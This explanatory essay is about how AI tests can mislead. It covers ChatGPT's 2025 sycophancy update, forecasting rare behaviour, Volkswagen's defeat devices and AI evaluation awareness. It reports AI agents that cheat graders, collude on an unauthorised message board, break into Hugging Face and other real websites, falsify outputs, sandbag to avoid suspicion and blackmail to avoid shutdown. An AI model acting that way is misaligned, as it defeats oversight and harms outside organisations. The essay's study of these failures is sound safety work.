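Users soon complained about the flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

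Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, which Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In its second, more specific account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. The update had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company described this as an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time,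 so it is unclear how much each one mattered.

The automatic evaluations had generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concern was mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release evaluations measured it. Its managers released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable, because testers may also have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI does not say in its account how often that had happened.

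A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. If the fault was common enough for the public to notice over a weekend, users in the test must have received plenty of sycophantic answers, many of which scored as successes on OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI says people were also using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in such advice than in help with computer code.

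OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. The new evaluations should catch a similar update but not a fault that nobody has identified yet, so the second promise may matter more.

### Training on approval

People's approval is an imperfect measure of how good an answer is, so training a chatbot to win approval can make its answers worse. Suppose users show a chatbot a weak business plan. Of those who get an honest answer, 60% give it a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of those who get a flattering one. If a new version flatters half of these users instead of a tenth, approval rises from 62% to 70%, while the share who get honest advice falls from 90% to 50%. Anyone who looked only at approval would conclude that the chatbot had improved.

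A second reward signal can prevent this if it has enough weight. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering answer 0, and that it has a weight of w in the total score, while user ratings have a weight of 1 − w. The scores are then

honest answer: w + 0.6 × (1 − w)

flattering answer: 0.8 × (1 − w).

The flattering answer wins if w is below one-sixth.

| Weight of the primary signal | Score of honest answer | Score of flattering answer |
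|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.175 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.150 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Two changes to the training might each lower the weight by 0.025. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so testing each one separately would reveal no problem. Together they put the flattering answer ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how changes that look harmless individually could have the combined effect that OpenAI described.

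Encainide and flecainide also did well on a misleading measure, the suppression of premature heartbeats, but the drugs' molecules did not change in response to it. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model to score higher, so an error in the score shapes the model itself. Testing the model with the same kind of score cannot reveal the error. OpenAI trained the April update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests compared the same kind of rating, among other measures.

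*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments that support this explanation. Sharma and colleagues showed that people's preferences can reward sycophantic answers in some settings. Wen and colleagues found that on complex questions and programming tasks, training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. The second result is more worrying because it affects people who are trying to check whether an answer is right.

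The remedy is to keep some measures out of training, which is hard to do. In October 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 92% of the new version's answers met the company's standards, up from 27% for the previous version. But OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so some of that gain may reflect training towards the test. Clinicians who rated answers to such conversations found 39% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, a smaller improvement, though measured against a different model. Their ratings were a useful second check but not fully independent, because OpenAI had recruited them and some clinicians in the same group had written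 ideal answers. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers.

### Rare faults among hundreds of millions of users

Flattery was common, but a small A/B test can miss a rare fault. If 10,000 people try an update for a week and none of them gets a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which would affect 150,000 people a week among 500 million.

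OpenAI published its October estimates only as percentages. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so even 0.15% of them would be more than 1.2 million people.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
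| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures count people who seem to be in difficulty, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Many would have been in the same state without it, and it may have helped some of them. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and include some false alarms. If its detection method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those errors would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in the second row.

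Estimating the harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT answers such people badly and how often a bad answer makes things worse. In OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm, 9% of the new model's answers fell short. But the company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so that rate can't be applied to all 1.2 million people. If the true rate were 1%, 12,000 people a week would still get a bad answer at a dangerous time.

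As of December 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and other harm. Some claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings about sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). Nine states have sued over similar concerns, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to help. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the company argues in court that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter law on products.

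### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may be able to estimate the risk of a rare answer before anyone has seen one. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a harmless answer doesn't mean that the question is safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each question in a test is to produce a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. If the model would give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, that probability is 0.0001. They measure it either by collecting many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular dangerous answer directly from the model.

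Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of questions will usually contain some with even higher ones. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n questions, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it to larger sets.

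For example, suppose a test of 1,000 questions gives the first two rows of this table. The value of −ln p falls by a third from the first row to the second, and the last two rows show the results if it keeps falling by a third with each row.

| Number of questions | −ln p | Chance that the worst question gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
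| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast would still be that wider use is likely to include a question that gets a dangerous answer about one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence. The remaining errors could be very large, so the method is better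 for deciding which risks to investigate than for stating a precise rate.

It also depends on the test questions coming from the same mix as the real ones. The experiments did not include attackers who change their approach when a request fails, or users who find new uses for a model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare behaviour by another method, reports that the results vary substantially with the mix of prompts. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas chatbots answer billions of questions a day. Someone also has to choose which behaviour to measure, so OpenAI could not have forecast sycophancy this way without first deciding to look for it.

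OpenAI has since developed a way to test new models on a more realistic mix of questions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the unreleased model write a new one. They then count undesired answers and look for new kinds of fault. For 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall at predicting behaviour than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. It was more useful when behaviour changed. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

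The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for cases in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. Another advantage of real conversations over invented test questions is that they give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

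## Volkswagen diesels: cars that behaved differently when tested

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that lowered emissions when it recognised an official test. Regulators were measuring the right pollutant, whereas OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 cars with this software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In the laboratory they met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times that limit.

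### One published test for all driving

A manufacturer may not sell a new car in the US until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets the emission limits. For the test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Contag, Li and colleagues describe the main American cycle in *How They Did It*. It imitates a drive through a city, lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles per hour. The test used those 11 miles to represent the 120,000 over which the car was supposed to stay clean.

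Regulators publish the whole test procedure so that any laboratory can repeat it and every manufacturer faces the same conditions. This is fair, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly when a car has to be clean. To prevent abuse, American law requires them to list and justify every feature that adjusts the emission controls to conditions such as speed or temperature, though this only helps if the list is honest. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device", with a few exceptions, such as features that protect the engine from damage.

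Volkswagen had reasons to want weaker emission controls on the road. Diesel engines can reduce nitrogen oxides by recirculating exhaust gas, but this produces more soot. Some of the cars also had a trap that stored nitrogen oxides. It filled within minutes, and the engine had to burn extra fuel to clear it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general said that Volkswagen's soot filter could last only 50,000 miles under normal load.

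### Three cars on Californian roads

A small research project exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* how they fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on a highway, in the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up and down a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also ran two of the cars through the official cycle in its laboratory. These two were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*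 (2015) later confirmed, and the third was a BMW.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta, 2012 | About 0.5 times the limit (2 runs) | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat, 2013 | About 0.4 times the limit (3 runs) | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road |

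The road tests started with warm engines, while the official cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. That difference should have lowered the emissions measured on the road.

A badly chosen road test could still have missed the problem. The Passat averaged six times the limit over nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set at about 120 kilometres per hour. The BMW's result suggests that a road test could also raise false suspicion, since a car may exceed a laboratory limit on a steep road because its emission controls can't cope. High emissions on one route therefore do not prove that anyone cheated. Thompson and colleagues accused no one and confined their conclusions to the three cars.

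### More tests and different tests

The laboratory results were precise. In three runs, the Passat averaged 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.002, against a limit of about 0.043. More runs would only have made regulators more confident. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs would have shown with 95% confidence that the car failed fewer than one laboratory test in 1,000. That would have been true, but it would not have shown how much the car polluted on the road.

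Now suppose that only half of a car's ordinary trips reveal the excess. The chance that five independent trips all miss it is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

and for ten trips it is about 1 in 1,000. On the official cycle, each run has no chance of revealing the excess, so the probability of missing it remains 100% however many runs there are. Testing more cars would not have helped either, because they carried the same kind of software.

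Enlarging a drug trial that leaves out vulnerable patients does not help either, but investigators can look for that gap by asking who will take the drug. The Volkswagens' software made the cars behave differently when they were being tested, so the more closely a laboratory reproduced the official cycle, the more certain it was to get the wrong result.

Volkswagen's American test centre may not have checked whether its cars behaved differently on the road. Michael Horn, then head of the company's American business, told Congress in October 2015 that he believed the centre's staff in Oxnard, California, tested cars on dynamometers and "didn't do independent road tests" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations*, 2016).

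### Sixteen months of other explanations

The road results showed that emissions were too high, but not why. After the study appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that the cause could be "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo for the same hearing, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015). Christopher Grundler, the EPA official responsible for vehicle emissions, testified that CARB had heard several plausible explanations, some chemical and some physical. A CARB spokesman told Kim and Kerley (*How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World*, 2015) that the company offered new ideas "in meeting after meeting", but that the laboratory kept finding the same result.

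In December 2014 Volkswagen began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to install new software that was supposed to solve the problem. CARB began testing repaired cars in May 2015, in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited improvement. It gave Volkswagen the results in July. In August both regulators told the company that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it could explain the emissions. On 3 September Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a defeat device.

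In a formal notice on 18 September 2015, the EPA said that about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal use. Volkswagen had fitted about 11 million vehicles worldwide with software that made them behave differently when tested.

CARB had good evidence of excess emissions more than a year before Volkswagen confessed. It did not know what was causing them, so it had to check each innocent explanation the company offered. The threat to withhold certificates probably mattered as much as the measurements, because it made Volkswagen responsible for explaining the results. Without it, the company might have kept proposing causes and repairs for much longer.

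### Tests that manufacturers could not predict

The regulators' main remedy was better black-box testing. On 25 September 2015 the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, without saying exactly what they would be. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars.

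The new approach produced a result in less than six weeks. In a letter of 2 November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it had tested two of the company's larger diesels, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, on "non-traditional defeat device screening cycles". Both showed the same kind of behaviour as the cars in the September notice. The testers discovered this by departing from the published schedule, without needing to understand the software. The Touareg also failed an ordinary certification test, so the old method would have revealed a problem with that car too. The EPA issued a second notice the same day, alleging emissions of up to nine times the limit. On 19 November Volkswagen told the agency that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device.

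Regulators already suspected Volkswagen, so a case involving another company is better evidence that the new tests worked. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software that raised emissions from about 104,000 Jeeps and Ram pickups, and said that its expanded testing had revealed the problem. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder applied West Virginia's comparison of laboratory and road emissions to five Fiat Chrysler diesels in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022.

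European officials were preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres, and most of its European data came from members of the group drafting the new rules. Since September 2017, new models in the European Union have had to pass an emissions test on real roads, using portable instruments. Roadside surveys of passing cars have since found that diesels approved under this rule emit much less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones.

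Road tests are harder to repeat than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and hills vary. On the Passat's long drive, emissions averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre with a standard deviation of 0.21. In the laboratory, the standard deviation was only about an eighth of the average. Regulators therefore have to allow a margin for variation, and the European rule at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. It makes sense to keep the published cycle for comparing cars and to use unpredictable tests to find cars that are clean only on that cycle.

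Nobody knows how many defeat devices the new tests miss. Some years later, CARB had nearly finished a new laboratory that would be better at detecting these devices, but it still urged manufacturers to disclose any unapproved software themselves.

### What inspecting the software added

Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them, covering eight years and more than a dozen Volkswagen Group models. Getting the same history from road tests would have required finding and driving a car with each version. The researchers also found a different device in the Fiat 500X. Exhaust measurements could not have shown who wrote the code, but the researchers found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written it for both Volkswagen and Fiat.

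The large search worked because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They first studied Volkswagen's software by hand, using technical documents that circulated among car enthusiasts, then wrote a program to find the same device elsewhere. That program could easily miss a device with a different design. The 406 results are also software versions, not cars, and finding suspicious code does not show how much a car pollutes.

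Contag and colleagues write that black-box testing makes it "nearly impossible" to discover a defeat device during a test. This is true of the official test cycle, but the West Virginia team also treated the cars as black boxes and found the excess emissions without reading any code. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who inspected the software, made a narrower claim in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*: "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

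### Human intent and a fixed program

People at Volkswagen decided to deceive the regulators. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions* reports that the company admitted three felonies, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty. Investigators could question employees and search for documents, although the department said the company had destroyed some. Large fines may also deter other manufacturers. None of these methods would work on a program whose behaviour nobody had intended.

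The program also could not learn to recognise new tests, so regulators gained an advantage as soon as they changed the tests, but its makers could revise it. DieselNet reports the American charge that Volkswagen described one software update as improving durability and emissions, when the company knew that it made cars reduce their emission controls sooner outside tests. Engineers needed time to write and install such a revision. An AI system that could recognise unfamiliar tests by itself would not need engineers to revise it first.

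Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, note that when software has defeated a test, it has mostly been because people intended it to. Some smartphones run faster during popular speed tests because their makers programmed them to. But similar behaviour can arise without anyone planning it. In one experiment, researchers bred "digital organisms", small programs that copied themselves and mutated. To keep the programs from copying themselves too fast, the researchers measured their rate of copying during particular episodes. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

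## AI agents under evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Engineers had to program Volkswagen's cars to recognise a test, but language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, pick up this ability in training without anyone intending it. Researchers call the ability evaluation awareness, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment (real use). The definition does not cover what a model does with the ability. A test is still good evidence if the model recognises it but behaves as it would anywhere else.

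### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark dedicated to measuring how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best models reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents working through a task with tools.

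Li and colleagues used newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They wrote 20 questions about where a transcript might have come from, such as whether a user would act on the answer or an evaluator would score it. For each model, they kept the best-performing set of up to five questions. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three companies' families did best, and Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku is also much smaller than Opus, so age explains only part of that rise. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that larger models detect tests better.

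A model that scores 0.89 still makes many mistakes, but it would not have to be right every time to spoil a test. It could misbehave only when a conversation looks less like a test than 99% of tests do, and so misbehave in just 1% of tests. If its ratings of tests and of real conversations form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 puts the average real conversation 1.73 standard deviations below the average test. The model's cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations below the average test, which is only about 0.6 below the average real conversation, so it would misbehave in 28% of real conversations.

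| AUROC | Share of tests with misbehaviour | Share of real conversations with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.76 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.89 | 1% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% |

This imaginary model makes full use of its ability. If it scored the same as Opus 4.6, its developer would underestimate the problem by a factor of 28. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely.

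The benchmark probably overstates how well models recognize tests unprompted. Li and colleagues treat its scores as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. Their reasoning assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

They also found that about 11% of the variation in how much real transcripts looked like tests depended on which model had written the replies. This is a problem for OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model, because the older model's style remained detectable even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

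### What models do with the knowledge

Some models mention tests without being asked, and Li and colleagues cite two examples. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report a developer publishes about a new model) that the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

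The figures for 2026 models mostly concern a related ability, awareness of the program that scores a model's work (the grader). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's written output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. These numbers come from different models and methods, so they do not form a trend.

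So a model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models it examined. A model may represent this difference without using it, so researchers have strengthened or suppressed the internal signal to see whether behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite three such studies, one of them by Anthropic, in which the intervention changed safety-relevant behaviour. These studies provide much the same kind of causal evidence as a trial, but they don't show how large the effect is in an ordinary test.

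A model may behave better during a test because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation is real. It may also hide how capable it is. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single transcript does not show how common the behaviour is.

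### Following the grader

Reinforcement learning shapes a model towards whatever its grader scores highly, as with the ChatGPT update that rewarded flattery. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to please the grader will act the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

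They generated thousands of fake style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles in which the grader prefers one thing and some other party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy does A instead of B, the measurement is

R(grader wants A, other party wants B) − R(grader wants B, other party wants A).

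A positive result means the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The researchers could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but models sometimes detect that such a prompt is a test. In one test that did state them, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a trap and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

The first experiments used matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The researchers took four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, made 36 retrained copies of each, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The grader's influence grew over training. Results for conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later snapshots were simply better at learning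 from documents.

The next test, of honesty, requires the model to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, then makes it choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
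|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken promises about as often before it read the fake documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The method passed most of its checks. The researchers trained three models, each to please a different known party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It reliably did so for the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because that training had worked least well. In models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward, the grader's measured influence rose from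 33 to 86 percentage points in one case but only from 2 to 15 in another.

These results show that reinforcement learning can produce grader-following, at least in coding tasks. They are weaker evidence about the models people use, since the snapshots had no safety training and the increase was small or unclear in two of the four main tests. But a model that does behave this way may pass an honesty test because it expects the grader to reward honesty, and passing is then little evidence of what it will do when no grader is present.

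Reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working, helps detect actions aimed at the grader but misses some of them. In the researchers' own tests, the early and late snapshots wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written sign of the reason.

### Training on cases like the test

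Developers who find misbehaviour in a test try to train it away. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to compare ways of correcting this behaviour.

Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though these examples looked much less like the test, in which the AI itself has to choose. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

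A good score on the dilemmas could therefore come from a model that had improved generally or from one that had improved only on dilemmas of that type. Someone who saw only the score would need the training records or a different test to tell which. The separate audits were such a test, and they showed the difference without anyone having to explain how either model worked.

Passing one test also doesn't rule out related faults. After models improved on the blackmail dilemmas, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog described simulations in which leading models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human to act for them. The researchers designed these simulations to find such failures, so the results show what models can do under pressure but don't measure how often they do it in actual use.

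### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what happened between 7 and 13 July. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in a post of the same name.

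The trouble started when an agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. Within hours, more than 50 other agents had posted there. Together they quickly found a general way to get the hidden text without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly inferred from it that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had plainly cheated, so they spent days trying to trick a check that OpenAI was not using.

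About 1,200 agents used the board that week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave in their chains of thought was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for resources they could share. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing its own score, unless those that ended their runs already expected to fail.

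The test contributed to this. The investigators estimated that 30 to 40% of its programs could not be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had to choose between giving up and cheating. Ordinary users also unknowingly set impossible tasks, but rarely for hundreds of agents that have hacking skills and can talk to each other.

Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though much of their conduct looks like deception. They falsified outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts and tried to alter records of what they had done. But the falsified outputs that the investigators saw were trials that anyone could easily notice, and the agents mainly targeted the automatic scorer. One of the most serious exceptions was an agent that submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

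This evidence has gaps. The investigation covered only the one week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, although OpenAI has stated that agents had been using such message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and the investigators could not run experiments on it because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also relied on AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In one case, an AI reader's summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, though the investigators saw no sign that this was deliberate.

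### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Claude was in a simulation without internet access according to its instructions, but a setup error had left it connected to the internet.

A model that accepted those instructions had some reason to think it could not harm anyone. Its actions caused real harm, and believing it was in a simulation may have made its behaviour worse. Testers usually worry about the opposite effect, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

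The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, so a faulty setup does not explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and its actions affected real people and organisations. That is 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 35%). The figure applies to one kind of challenge with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. It does show that a few dozen runs are enough to reveal a common fault if the model does not hide it.

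In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken more unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. These occurred during evaluations and in the company's own use of Claude. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

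Testing an agent without internet access protects outsiders but somewhat weakens the evidence. An agent that will work on the internet should be tested in conditions that resemble it, and the missing connection may give the agent another clue that the work is not real. Drug developers face a milder form of this problem. The men who took TGN1412 had volunteered, and the drug could not harm anyone outside the trial.

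### How people found the misbehaviour

Investigators learned about all these incidents from records of what the agents had done and written, without having to decode the models' internal computations. Black-box methods succeeded here, although mostly after the harm had been done.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring about break-ins that leave such signs and that Claude can recognise, but much less so about other kinds of misbehaviour.

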